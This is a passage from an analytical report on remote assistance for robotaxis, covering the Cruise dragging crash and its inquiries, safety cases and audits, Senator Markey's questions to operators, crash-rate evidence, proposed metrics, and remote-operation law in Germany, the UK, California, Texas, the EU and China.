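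The remote staff's main weakness was their place in the control structure. The ADS sent them a request and then acted without waiting for the answer, so by the time they were informed, they could no longer change its decision. Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote assistance after any collision is worth the delay to traffic. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024), he suggests that Cruise may have chosen the immediate pull-over because the public and city officials had complained so much about robotaxis blocking lanes. The published reports do not confirm this. If he is right, part of the explanation lies at the top of the table, where officials pressed for clear lanes and nobody made sure that cars would still remain stopped after hitting someone.

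Incident managers relied on a severity label when they could have asked the people who supplied it. Cruise had a written procedure for serious incidents, but at least one employee said the team abandoned it because it took too much manual work. If people dropped the procedure in their first real emergency, it was probably too complicated, and a rehearsal might have revealed that.

The executives understandably focused on the Nissan, because they had a video showing that its driver had hit the woman first, and the headlines left this out. But because they could explain who started the crash, they paid less attention to what their own car had done next. On the afternoon of 3 October, engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve the detection of people close to or under a car. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the fleet's overall safety record,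 and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". That record was weak evidence on this question, because very few trips test what a car does after running someone over.

The public bodies that understood the crash first had the least power to act. City officials saw the dragging on 3 October but had no authority over robotaxi permits. NHTSA received the full video that afternoon and opened an investigation 13 days later. The DMV, which could suspend the permits, learned of the dragging from another agency and did not receive its own copy of the video until 13 October. The utilities regulator gave Cruise 14 days to answer its questions, and Cruise used all of that time. Cruise could legally run the same software on San Francisco's streets for three weeks after the crash.

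### What a software inquiry would have missed

Cruise told NHTSA that its software update would have kept the car still on 2 October. This was the most urgent repair, and an inquiry limited to the software would have found it. But it would have had no reason to recommend most of the following changes, which come from Quinn Emanuel, Koopman or the analysis above:

- Remote staff call 911 as soon as they suspect an injury.
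- Incident managers speak to the remote assistants and on-scene staff straight away, using a scripted handover, and keep a log.
- The crash video triggers its own alert as soon as it is ready.
- One person leads the response, with a small team that stays in place until the crisis is over.
- A senior engineer and a regulatory lawyer approve every crash report.
- The company pauses the fleet after a severe injury until it understands the cause.
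- Agencies that receive crash evidence share it with the one that controls the permit.

Each would help in crashes with quite different technical causes. If a Cruise car had hit someone because a brake failed, the remote staff would still have needed to call an ambulance, and managers would still have needed to hear from them.

The two commissioned reports also had gaps because Cruise limited their scope. Quinn Emanuel left the safety of the cars and operations to engineers, while Exponent left out Cruise's overall safety systems and culture. An inquiry divided this way can cover both software and people but miss the connection between them. Here, neither firm was responsible for examining whether remote staff should have called 911, or who had decided that a car could move after a side impact with a possible pedestrian.

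### The Tempe crash

The best-known earlier crash of this kind involved a car with a safety operator on board. On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone, and investigators would have needed little more evidence to attribute the crash to human error alone.

The NTSB's investigation went further, finding that the ADS had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the ADS was driving. It had also cut the crew from two operators to one, who then watched an automated system alone for hours. Managers could check recordings of operators at work, a feedback channel in CAST's terms,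 but rarely did.

The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, and Arizona's weak oversight. In the journal *Safety Science*, Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues later used the crash to compare accident analysis methods. The crash suits this comparison because a method that covers only the operator, or only the software, leaves out causes that the board documented.

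### Whether analysts agree

If two competent teams can apply the same method to the same crash and identify different causes, a company may fix whatever its chosen team happened to notice. HFACS only requires analysts to choose from a list, which should make agreement easier. Its developers have reported good agreement, but Nikki Olsen and Steven Shorrock reported low agreement in 2010 after testing an Australian military version at an air traffic control unit. People often disagreed with each other and with their own classifications of the same incidents months earlier. CAST and AcciMap leave more to judgement, so there is little reason to expect closer agreement from them.

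The Cruise crash is an informal example of how far conclusions can differ. Koopman relied on Exponent's data but judged the ADS more harshly than Exponent did. He pointed out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, but the robotaxi accelerated. He also accused Exponent of changing its standard, comparing the car to a highly skilled robot when it sped up and to an ordinary human when it failed to brake in time. This criticism is fair, because a company that justifies acceleration by its software's precise predictions should also have to explain why the software did not predict the collision in the next lane.

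The inquiries also differed on intent. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's employees had meant to mislead regulators, and noted that they had sent NHTSA the full video on the first day. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a charge that includes intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Neither document alone is enough to establish what individual employees intended, because Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and did not interview the regulators, and a company may accept an agreement with prosecutors partly to avoid a trial.

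These disagreements are more about fault and motive than remedies. Exponent and Koopman would both have kept the car still, and Quinn Emanuel and Koopman both wanted managers to hear from remote staff much sooner. A company can therefore act on the shared recommendations before the arguments about blame are settled. It can also have a second team analyse the crash separately and compare recommendations, to reduce the effect of one team's judgement.

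### Is anyone still answerable?

Critics object that an explanation with causes at every level leaves nobody to blame. If the software, the contractors, the managers and the regulators all contributed, each person involved can blame the other causes. The objection has some force against Quinn Emanuel's report, because it attributes Cruise's failings partly to "lack of coordination" and an "us versus them" mentality, for which no single employee is responsible.

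A narrow inquiry can blame the wrong person. In the Cruise case, it could have blamed the paralegal who filed the false report. A wider inquiry found that he did not know about the dragging, that more senior people who had been told of it approved or oversaw his work, and that the company let him decide alone whether the ten-day report needed changes. The wider inquiry makes responsibility clearer because it separates the person who filed the report from the people who had the knowledge and authority to correct it.

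A wider explanation of an accident does not guarantee that people with more authority will face consequences. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Courts and regulators decide on punishment under their own rules, and a safety inquiry has a different purpose. If an inquiry also punishes people, witnesses have a reason to stay silent. Dismissals can have a similar effect. For example, Cruise's layoffs made it harder to reach the remote assistants.

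Safety investigators can still make their findings hard to evade by assigning each change to a particular role. Quinn Emanuel's recommendation that a regulatory lawyer and either a chief safety officer or a senior engineer approve each crash report is much better than "improve coordination", which gives nobody a task. Those two people will have to explain any important omission from the next report.

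## What evidence shows that remote support is safe

A company should know whether its remote support works before there is an accident to investigate. It can set out its reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a robotaxi, the system includes the remote assistants. Koopman writes that robotaxis will certainly have remote assistants, and that what matters is whether the vehicle and the assistant together are acceptably safe.

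The top claim in Waymo's safety case is an "absence of unreasonable risk". Its engineers break down the possible hazards, set acceptance criteria and check the evidence before a release. A company could use four subclaims to argue that remote assistance is safe, but each has proved false at least once on public roads.

| Subclaim | Evidence it needs | A known failure |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS asks whenever it needs help | Human review of ordinary driving, including trips without a request | Waymo cars left stopped school buses in autumn 2025 because of a software fault |
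| The assistant's answer is right | Independent review of a random sample of answers | An assistant answered "No" about the Austin school bus |
| The ADS catches a wrong answer | Deliberately false answers in simulation, and logs of rejected advice | A Waymo car entered a junction on red in January 2024 after a wrong command |
| Help arrives in time | Waiting times in ordinary service and in a rehearsed surge | Cars waited at dark junctions during the San Francisco blackout |

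Even when remote staff respond quickly, their help comes too late if the vehicle has already acted. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi alerted remote staff after hitting a pedestrian but started to pull over without waiting for them. The safety argument therefore also has to cover when the vehicle must wait, and include evidence that it can do so without creating a new danger.

Evidence also goes out of date when a new prompt, city, software release or increase in fleet size makes an old test irrelevant. For example, the confirmation rules that Waymo still used during the blackout may have been safe for a few hundred cars, but nobody had shown that they were safe for a fleet ten times as large.

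### A worked argument for dark traffic lights

In an invented example, a company claims that its cars, with remote assistance, enter a dark junction against a police officer's signal no more than once in 10,000 crossings. Its engineers test the claim on 10,000 recorded crossings. In 500 of them, an officer signals the car to wait.

The ADS requests help in 490 of the 500 cases and drives into the junction without requesting it in the other ten. Assistants wrongly approve about 1% of the requests, or five. The ADS rejects three of those approvals because it detects crossing traffic, and acts on the other two. The total is 12 unsafe crossings, so the claim is false.

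The calculation also shows which subclaim is weakest. Perfect assistants would prevent only two of the 12 unsafe crossings, because they received no request in the other ten. The company would do better to improve how the ADS recognises police officers, or to keep its cars away from junctions they are managing.

The fourth subclaim needs a separate test because recorded crossings contain no data on queues. The company could replay all the requests from a real blackout to the number of assistants normally on shift and time their answers. It would also have to mix test requests into ordinary work without telling the assistants which ones are tests, because people pay more attention when they know they are being tested.

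### What the standards ask for

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, is the main standard for safety cases for autonomous vehicles. Koopman was its principal author. The standard requires an independently assessed safety case that covers the whole product and its operation. It lists hazards and topics that the safety case must address, but doesn't prescribe a design or a maximum crash rate. It also requires companies to track indicators that would reveal false claims in the safety case once the vehicles are in service. For remote assistance, an obvious indicator would be the rate of wrong answers.

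The industry's own document on remote assistance is narrower. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a programme of an SAE affiliate, released it as a best practice in 2023. Interiano writes that Aurora, a member, led the effort to define remote assistance as distinct from remote control. Under the document's definition, only the automated driving system decides how to carry out advice safely. The document also covers training and how to respond to the event that triggers a request. According to Koopman, it separates remote work with vehicles, such as monitoring and dispatch, from work with people, such as customer support and calls with the police.

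These definitions help a company decide who may do what, but they don't show that the advice is safe. In his letter to Waymo, Markey (2026) complained that the document doesn't identify the risks that remote assistance could introduce.

British guidance deals more directly with remote operators. *Human factors for remote operations of vehicles* (Flex 1887, 2025), from the British Standards Institution (BSI), covers how to select and train people who monitor, assist or drive vehicles remotely, how to assess and maintain their competence, and how to design their workstations. It currently applies only to development testing and advanced trials, so it does not cover a company with thousands of cars in commercial service.

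A company's safety management system complements its safety case with day-to-day routines. Nuro describes a fatigue programme that includes a policy, risk management, checks that the measures work, and efforts to promote safe habits among staff. Aurora lets staff report safety concerns without fear of retaliation and tracks each report until someone resolves it. If assistants start to find a prompt confusing, managers can learn from their reports that the evidence for "the answer is right" no longer holds.

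All of this is voluntary unless a law, permit or contract requires it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance operations. Zoox is a partial exception because it runs its robotaxis under a federal exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements.

### Waymo's audits of November 2025

In November 2025, Waymo announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited two of its programmes over several months. Waymo says it is the first autonomous driving company to complete independent audits of both.

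The auditors judged the remote assistance programme against the AVSC best practice. They reviewed training and how staff carry out the procedures, and watched operations during a visit of several days. Waymo told the senator that the auditors also examined cybersecurity and whether the work met the definition of assistance rather than driving. TÜV SÜD concluded that Waymo's policies and practices follow the best practice.

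The second audit examined how Waymo manages its safety case. The auditors read the policies for making claims and finding evidence, and interviewed staff to check that they follow those policies consistently. They used two criteria: another AVSC best practice, on assessing safety cases, and ISO 15026-2, an international standard for this kind of argument.

An outside check of this kind is stronger evidence than a company's own assurance. An auditor can discover that assistants skip training, that uncertified staff answer difficult requests, or that a tool described as advisory steers the car. These faults would undermine any claim about safety, and spending a few days on site is a reasonable way to look for them.

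But a good procedure can still produce bad answers. Waymo's announcement doesn't report how often assistants gave wrong answers, how long vehicles waited for a response, or how often the ADS accepted unsafe advice. A month later, the blackout produced more requests than the assistants could answer promptly, and in January an assistant gave the false answer in Austin. Neither event means that TÜV SÜD made a mistake, because both could have happened even if Waymo had followed every procedure the auditors checked.

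The audit's criterion also limits what its result shows. Companies in the industry wrote the best practice, and if Markey is right that it fails to identify the risks of remote assistance, an auditor could confirm that a company follows it without checking whether the company controls those risks. Waymo also cites the audit as evidence that its cars are "indeed autonomous according to industry best practices". That finding is about how the industry classifies the work, and it would hold however often assistants gave wrong answers.

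### The senator's fourteen questions

On 3 February 2026, Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed that some of the company's assistants work in the Philippines. Less than two weeks later, Carter (2026), a Republican congressman, asked the Department of Transportation to investigate overseas assistants, so the concern was bipartisan.

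Answers to several of Markey's questions would have provided the evidence that a safety case needs. He asked how often vehicles start a remote session, per mile or per trip, and what share of sessions change the vehicle's driving plan. He also asked how long requests wait before a person starts handling them, and asked for details of every crash or near miss that remote assistance contributed to.

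All seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. They gave different reasons in their letters:

- Waymo called the figure a trade secret that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It added that the raw number of requests is not material, because the ADS resolves most of them before anyone answers.
- May Mobility wrote that its rate keeps changing and that companies do not measure it in a standard way, so a comparison could mislead.
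- Nuro said that a detailed public answer could create security weaknesses, compromise privacy or disclose proprietary information.
- Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies and that it is confident in its procedures.
- Tesla left the question out of its reply and cited trade secrets for what it had not answered.

Motional gave the changing mix of reasons for its requests but no rate, and Zoox gave no figure either.

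May Mobility's concern about comparability is reasonable. In an example from Markey's own letter, a former Waymo remote operator reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day, while Waymo had reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The two figures may count different things. That is a reason for the companies to agree on a definition, and they already have a consortium that writes such definitions.

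Waymo is also right that a count of requests is a poor measure of safety. But Markey had asked for the share of requests that changed the driving plan, which would have addressed much of that objection. The argument about competition is weaker, because California's regulator already publishes data that Hubbard used to calculate how often Waymo's cars stop for remote assistance, and Waymo has kept expanding. Nuro's concern may justify keeping network details secret, but a quarterly average probably wouldn't help an attacker.

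A car that often requests help could be safer than one that rarely does, even if frequent requests also mean, as the senator's office suggests, that the companies exaggerate their cars' autonomy. The companies have said nothing about their assistants' wrong answers, which is a more serious gap in the evidence. Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time, so it has data on wrong answers that it has not published.

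The office found that only Waymo uses assistants overseas, and that they make up about half of its remote assistance staff. They need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. The other companies require an American licence, although Motional exempts a few agents who cannot get one because of a physical disability. These findings do not show how well the assistants do their work.

The letters also show that working conditions and training differ widely between companies. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, by day or night. May Mobility's agents work shifts of under eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla's operators typically spend 7.5 hours actively working. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days, and Waymo recertifies its agents every six months. If the companies published comparable error rates, researchers could begin to find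 out which of these differences affect safety.

### What a crash rate measures

Crash rates are the strongest evidence of safety on the road. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of average human drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
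|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row represents about three crashes, compared with an estimated 58 for human drivers. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths alone.

Independent researchers have reached a similar conclusion. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. Robotaxi companies have to report scrapes that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the description of each crash and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below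 that of human drivers.

Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out that only Waymo publishes the mileage needed for this calculation, so nobody can work out comparable rates for the other companies.

This is good evidence that Waymo's service, as a whole, causes fewer injuries than the driving it replaces. But remote assistants were available throughout those miles. Waymo writes that remote assistance has been part of the design from the beginning and helped the company expand safely. The low crash rate therefore reflects the cars and the people together, and does not establish that the ADS would do as well alone.

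Waymo's crash record also does not establish that the assistants do no harm. Suppose their wrong answers caused one injury crash in every 100 million miles. That would account for about three of the roughly 180 injury crashes in the record. Removing them would lower the rate only from 0.67 to 0.66 per million miles, far too small a change to notice. The assistants might also have prevented dozens of crashes, or none, and no one could tell which from the total.

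The crash comparison misses many failures of remote support because they don't cause a crash, as when the Waymo car passed the school bus in Austin or when a car blocks an ambulance. Waymo also counts only crashes in which something touched its car, because police databases leave out vehicles that nothing touched. This makes the comparison fair, but it excludes cases like the red-light error of January 2024, when a moped rider fell, apparently in reaction to the car.

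The federal crash reports don't supply the missing evidence. May Mobility and Zoox referred the senator to them when he asked about crashes involving remote assistance, but Teoh and colleagues found that the operator-type field does not distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. Among the 736 crashes they analysed, all 372 with the operator listed as "none" were Waymo's, and all 112 with only a remote operator listed were Cruise's, although both companies used remote assistants. Comparing these two groups would therefore mean comparing two companies. Teoh and colleagues recommend separate codes for remote driving and remote assistance, a record of who or what was in control just before impact, and compulsory mileage reports by month and place.

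For a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi, the right figure is the crash rate of the car and its remote support combined, since the passenger gets both. A company that wants to use fewer remote assistants, or a regulator deciding whether to allow this, needs to know what the assistants contribute to safety.

Simulation could help show whether remote support is safe. Waymo has used it to reconstruct fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and test whether its ADS would have avoided them. It could also simulate recorded requests for remote assistance, once with the assistant's real answer, once with no answer and once with a wrong one. Comparing the first two runs would give an estimate of how much the assistants help, and the third would show how much damage a mistake could do.

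### Five measures that would separate people from software

The senator's questions, the companies' records and the research on queues and human error suggest five measures. None is enough by itself, because a company can improve one by making another worse.

A company should report how many requests per mile the automated driving system sends, how many of them a person answers, and how many answers change what the vehicle does. Waymo already tracks requests by city and time of day. A falling rate may mean that the software has improved, or only that it more often fails to request help when it should.

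To measure the wrong-answer rate, reviewers would check a random sample of answers without knowing who gave them. If they found no mistakes in 3,000 answers, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 is wrong. The company should report the rate separately for each type of question, since thousands of correct answers about whether a cabin is clean would otherwise hide mistakes about school buses. Reviewers also need video from after each answer to catch any that had gone out of date by the time the car moved.

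**Share of wrong answers caught.** Waymo already runs tests with unsafe paths, and companies could run similar tests with false statements about signals, signs and gestures. They should also count how many of the assistants' real mistakes the ADS caught, because whatever misled the assistant, such as low sun, may mislead the ADS too.

Together, these three measures give the rate at which cars act on wrong answers. If people answer five requests per 1,000 miles and get one in 1,000 wrong, and the ADS catches nine in ten of those mistakes, a car acts on a wrong answer once every two million miles. At the four million miles a week that Waymo's fleet was driving in February, this would happen about twice a week. A company should know about every such mistake, even though most would hurt nobody.

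**Waiting time at the 99th percentile.** This is the time within which 99 out of 100 requests get an answer. Waymo told the senator that the average response takes "a matter of seconds", but an average can hide a few very long waits. Under the assumptions of the Erlang C formula, and if assistants take requests in order, the chance of waiting longer than a time *t* is:

*P(wait > t) = P(wait) × e^(−(N − A) × t / h)*

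Here *N* is the number of assistants, *A* the load and *h* the average handling time. With 70 assistants, a load of 65 and a handling time of one minute, the average wait across all requests is about five seconds. One request in 100 waits longer than 45 seconds before an assistant starts to look at the scene.

Companies should measure response time from when the ADS sends a request until it receives the answer. They should count requests that the ADS resolves while waiting separately, because leaving them out could remove many of the longest delays. A quarterly figure could also hide an evening of severe delays, so companies should publish the figure for the worst hour too.

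**Missed requests for help** are the hardest to measure, because a vehicle that wrongly drives on leaves no request to review. Koopman puts this problem first among his safety concerns about remote assistance. Reviewers could watch random samples of ordinary driving, but serious missed requests are so rare that reviewers might watch for months without finding one.

They would find more by searching the logs for situations where mistakes are especially dangerous, such as stopped school buses, officers directing traffic and closed lanes. Records from outside the company can also reveal cases that its software missed, as the cameras on Austin's school buses did in 2025.

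## Who is legally responsible and what the rules require

Laws on remotely supervised vehicles mostly cover who may do remote work, how quickly a company must deal with a car that is in the way, and who pays when somebody is hurt. They usually don't require companies to disclose their remote assistants' error rates. Jurisdictions differ mainly in whether they place legal duties on a person or on a company.

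| | Remote role | Qualification | Required response | Records and reports | Who answers for injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Technical supervisor, a natural person | Technical qualification, training, driving licence | Approve or refuse manoeuvres, switch off the ADS, contact passengers after a stop | Vehicle's keeper stores data on interventions | Keeper and its insurer, without proof of fault |
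| United Kingdom | Licensed operator, normally a company | Repute, finances and competence; details to come | Detect and respond to problems during the trip | Regulator can demand safety information | Insurer first, which can then recover the money |
| California | Remote assistant or remote driver | Valid licence for assistants; permit and clean record for drivers | Answer emergency calls within 30 seconds | Crashes and immobilized vehicles | Whoever is liable under ordinary injury law, usually the company |
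| Texas | Fleet support specialist | None specific to the role | Be reachable while the vehicle is running | Emergency plan filed with the state | Ordinary injury law |

### Germany

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, defines the *technical supervisor* as a natural person who can switch off the ADS and approve manoeuvres for it. When the vehicle cannot continue by itself, it proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if the data are good enough and it would not endanger anyone. If the vehicle stops in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers immediately and take any steps needed for traffic safety.

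An ordinance known as the AFGBV, as adopted in 2022, requires supervisors to have training, a driving licence, and an engineering degree or a state technician's qualification in a relevant field. No other jurisdiction in the table requires as much. But an engineering degree is weak evidence that someone can read a police officer's gesture on a screen. A test with recorded requests would measure that skill directly.

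The vehicle's *keeper*, usually the company that runs it, must maintain it and make sure somebody carries out the supervisor's duties. The keeper must also store data whenever a supervisor intervenes and give them to the Federal Motor Transport Authority on request.

A separate ordinance has allowed remote driving since 1 December 2025, as a five-year trial. Unlike a technical supervisor, the person at the remote station counts as the vehicle's driver and has a driver's legal duties.

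### The United Kingdom

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a trip with no one on board who could take over is a *no-user-in-charge* journey. A licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the trip. The *authorised self-driving entity*, which will often be the manufacturer or the software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. One company may hold both roles.

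The Act regulates the operator and leaves most of the rules for individual remote workers to later regulations. This lets the regulator hold a company responsible for a bad prompt or an understaffed shift without first finding an employee at fault. The regulator can fine either company or restrict what it does. Withholding safety information from the regulator or giving it false information can be a crime, and the offence is more serious if someone is then killed or badly hurt. That would matter in a case like that of Cruise, whose first reports didn't mention that its vehicle had dragged a pedestrian.

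Much of this is not yet in force. In June 2025, ministers announced that pilot driverless passenger services could begin in spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme, and that they planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. The exact training and staffing requirements for British control centres will remain uncertain until the operator licensing regulations take effect.

### California

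California has the most detailed rules on remote workers. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, approved in April 2026, defines a remote assistant much as SAE does. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends the same requirements to fleets in commercial service.

A remote driver needs a state permit and must have held a licence for the previous three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault injury crash in that time. The driver must also have had no drink-driving conviction in the previous ten years, and the company must assess the risk of fatigue. A remote assistant needs only a valid driving licence, training, and certification for each type of request. The DMV told the legislature that a foreign licence meets the licence requirement, according to the Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department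 of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo's assistants in the Philippines can therefore keep advising cars in California.

The committee also noticed that no rule limits the working hours of remote robotaxi drivers. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, and California's taxi drivers have a separate limit.

The legal requirements depend largely on whether a person is a remote driver or a remote assistant, but California's definitions of the two roles overlap, as SAE's do. If a court agreed with Koopman that supplying a fact about the scene is part of driving, assistants might need a remote driver's permit to give thousands of routine answers. The DMV probably did not intend this, since it wrote separate rules for assistants. It could remove the doubt by defining remote driving by where the person's input enters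 the ADS, as Shi and colleagues propose.

Some definitions of a remote driver include people inside the vehicle. California defines a remote driver as anyone outside the driver's seat who performs the driving task in real time, which could include a safety monitor braking from the passenger seat. Shi and colleagues note that SAE's definition also allows a remote driver to sit inside the vehicle, while British guidance and several other documents define the remote driver as someone outside it.

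The company must tell the California DMV how it assigns requests and how it decides how many assistants to have available. Its safety case must include response times, average and maximum latency, and the tests showing that the service can cope with that latency. The DMV sets no maximum for latency or for the number of vehicles per assistant.

Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. The person who answers must have situational awareness of the vehicle but need not be a remote assistant, because the regulations also count customer support and dispatch as remote operations. A company could therefore answer a firefighter's call in time, but the firefighter might still have to wait for someone who can get the car moved.

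Police officers can issue a *notice of noncompliance* when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer reports a clear danger of injury. The Assembly Transportation Committee points out that the notice has no set penalty and that the police do not have to send the DMV a copy. If a company failed to forward a notice, the DMV might never learn of it.

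The DMV's stronger power is its control over permits. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so in August 2023 it had to persuade Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. It can now also reduce a company's fleet size, operating hours or service area, or require a person on board, and in November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

Companies must also report every *immobilization*, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away. The report covers how long the car stood there, what staff tried first, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or a railway. The definition leaves out a car that waits ten minutes for a remote assistant and then drives on. Under this definition, only 63 of Waymo's 1,593 stops during the San Francisco blackout would have counted.

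The governor signed another law, SB 1246, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2028 (CalMatters, *SB 1246*, 2026). Companies will have to send a local technician immediately after a crash or a request from emergency officials, warn cities about fleet-wide failures, and give the DMV quarterly data on response times, which the DMV will publish in summary. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists fines of up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician. Cities will be able to sue for these fines themselves, whereas San Francisco had no comparable power over Cruise in 2023.

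### Texas, the European Union and China

Texas regulated driverless cars lightly until 2026. Under Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, companies now need state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially, and the state can suspend that authorisation if a vehicle endangers the public. A company's emergency plan must explain how police and fire crews can reach a *fleet support specialist* whenever a vehicle is in operation. Since 2017, Texas law has treated the owner of the ADS as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences, so a remote assistant in another state would not normally get the ticket.

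EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of vehicle types with an automated driving system (ADS). It provides for a "remote intervention operator" outside the vehicle, who may help the ADS but not drive the vehicle. The regulation leaves traffic law and most questions of liability to the member states, so approving a vehicle does not determine who pays if a remote worker makes a mistake.

China is the clearest example of a fixed staffing limit. In December 2023, its transport ministry issued guidelines setting a ratio of one remote worker for every three driverless taxis, which has since been loosened. Liability rules vary by city. In Shenzhen, when a driverless car is responsible for a crash, its owner or manager compensates the victim and can then claim against the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

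### What US federal law leaves out

The federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, while the states license drivers. A remote assistant fits neither category well, and Markey's office found no federal standard for the job. In July 2026 Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from the San Francisco area, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. Supporters say it would set nationwide standards to keep driverless vehicles from interfering with emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

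NHTSA's crash reporting order is the main federal source of data. Companies must report a crash above a set level of harm or damage if the ADS was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The order therefore covers Tesla's collisions under remote control. It does not cover a Waymo passing a school bus without hitting anyone, a car blocking an ambulance, or a remote assistant's wrong answer that the ADS rejected. California now requires crash reports in the same format, which does not separate remote driving from remote assistance. Companies would have to keep filing these reports with the state even if the federal government dropped its order.

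### One wrong answer in three legal systems

Suppose a robotaxi stops at roadworks because a worker has raised a hand. It prompts a remote assistant to say whether the worker is telling it to wait. The assistant answers "no", and the car moves off and hits a pedestrian whom the worker was letting across.

**In Germany**, the pedestrian can claim from the keeper, or directly from the keeper's insurer, without proving that anyone was careless. The keeper can escape liability only in narrow circumstances, such as force majeure. A careless pedestrian might receive less. The limit on compensation for personal injury is €10 million, twice the usual amount, because the vehicle was using an autonomous driving function.

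The pedestrian could also sue the technical supervisor but would have to prove negligence, whereas a human driver has to disprove it. The keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover the supervisor. Prosecutors could separately consider charging the supervisor with negligent bodily injury.

It is less clear how the keeper and the manufacturer would divide the cost. A German vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people, so the keeper could argue that the ADS should have stayed put. The manufacturer could reply that the pedestrian was hidden and that only the worker's signal revealed the danger. From 9 December 2026, a revised EU directive makes clear that software counts as a product, which should help people injured by newly marketed systems to claim against the software's developer.

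**In the United Kingdom**, assuming the full scheme is in force, the vehicle's insurer would pay first under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 if the car was driving itself. It probably was, because the assistant neither controlled its motion nor watched it in order to intervene immediately. If a remote driver had been steering, the pedestrian would probably need to bring an ordinary negligence claim.

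The insurer could then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The licensed operator might be responsible for poor training, and the self-driving entity for a misleading prompt or for software that relied too heavily on the answer. The regulator and the courts have not yet settled how to divide responsibility between the two, though the division matters less when one company holds both roles.

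California has no special scheme that pays the pedestrian first. The pedestrian would probably sue the robotaxi company, claiming that its assistant was negligent and that the vehicle or its software was defective. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. If the assistant worked for an outside vendor, the company might argue that the vendor was responsible, and the pedestrian would reply that the company wrote the prompt, ran the training and controlled the work.

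The California DMV requires manufacturers to show that they can pay for injuries their vehicles cause, and state law sets the amount at $5 million, so money to pay a judgment should be available. But the pedestrian still has to prove liability, and the company holds the best evidence, such as the video, the prompt and the assistant's record.

California law defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle with no one in the driver's seat as the person who causes the technology to engage. That definition does not fit a remote assistant who joins partway through a trip. The DMV could restrict the company's permit regardless of what a court decided about damages.

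The German and British arrangements are better for the pedestrian, who does not have to work out whether a person or a program made the decisive mistake. But an insurer can pay a claim without anyone rewriting the prompt, so these arrangements do less to make the company correct the mistake, and the regulator has to ensure that it does.

### Fixed limits or duties to perform

The debate over SB 1246 centred on whether the law should tell companies how to run a control centre. Early versions required one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles. All remote staff would also have to be in the United States and hold a California driving licence, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. According to the California Legislature's *SB 1246* analysis, amendments loosened the ratio to one worker for every five vehicles and replaced a rule that technicians arrive within 10 minutes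 with a target of 20 minutes in 90% of cases.

Dave Cortese, the state senator who wrote the bill, argued that first responders have no time to wait for understaffed remote operators who are each responsible for dozens of vehicles. *No Driver, No Oversight?*, published by his office, adds that the people responsible for remote operations should know California's traffic laws. Fixed limits are also easier to enforce, because an inspector can count the people in a room and check their licences, while a rule about wrong answers or waiting times depends on data that the companies have refused to publish.

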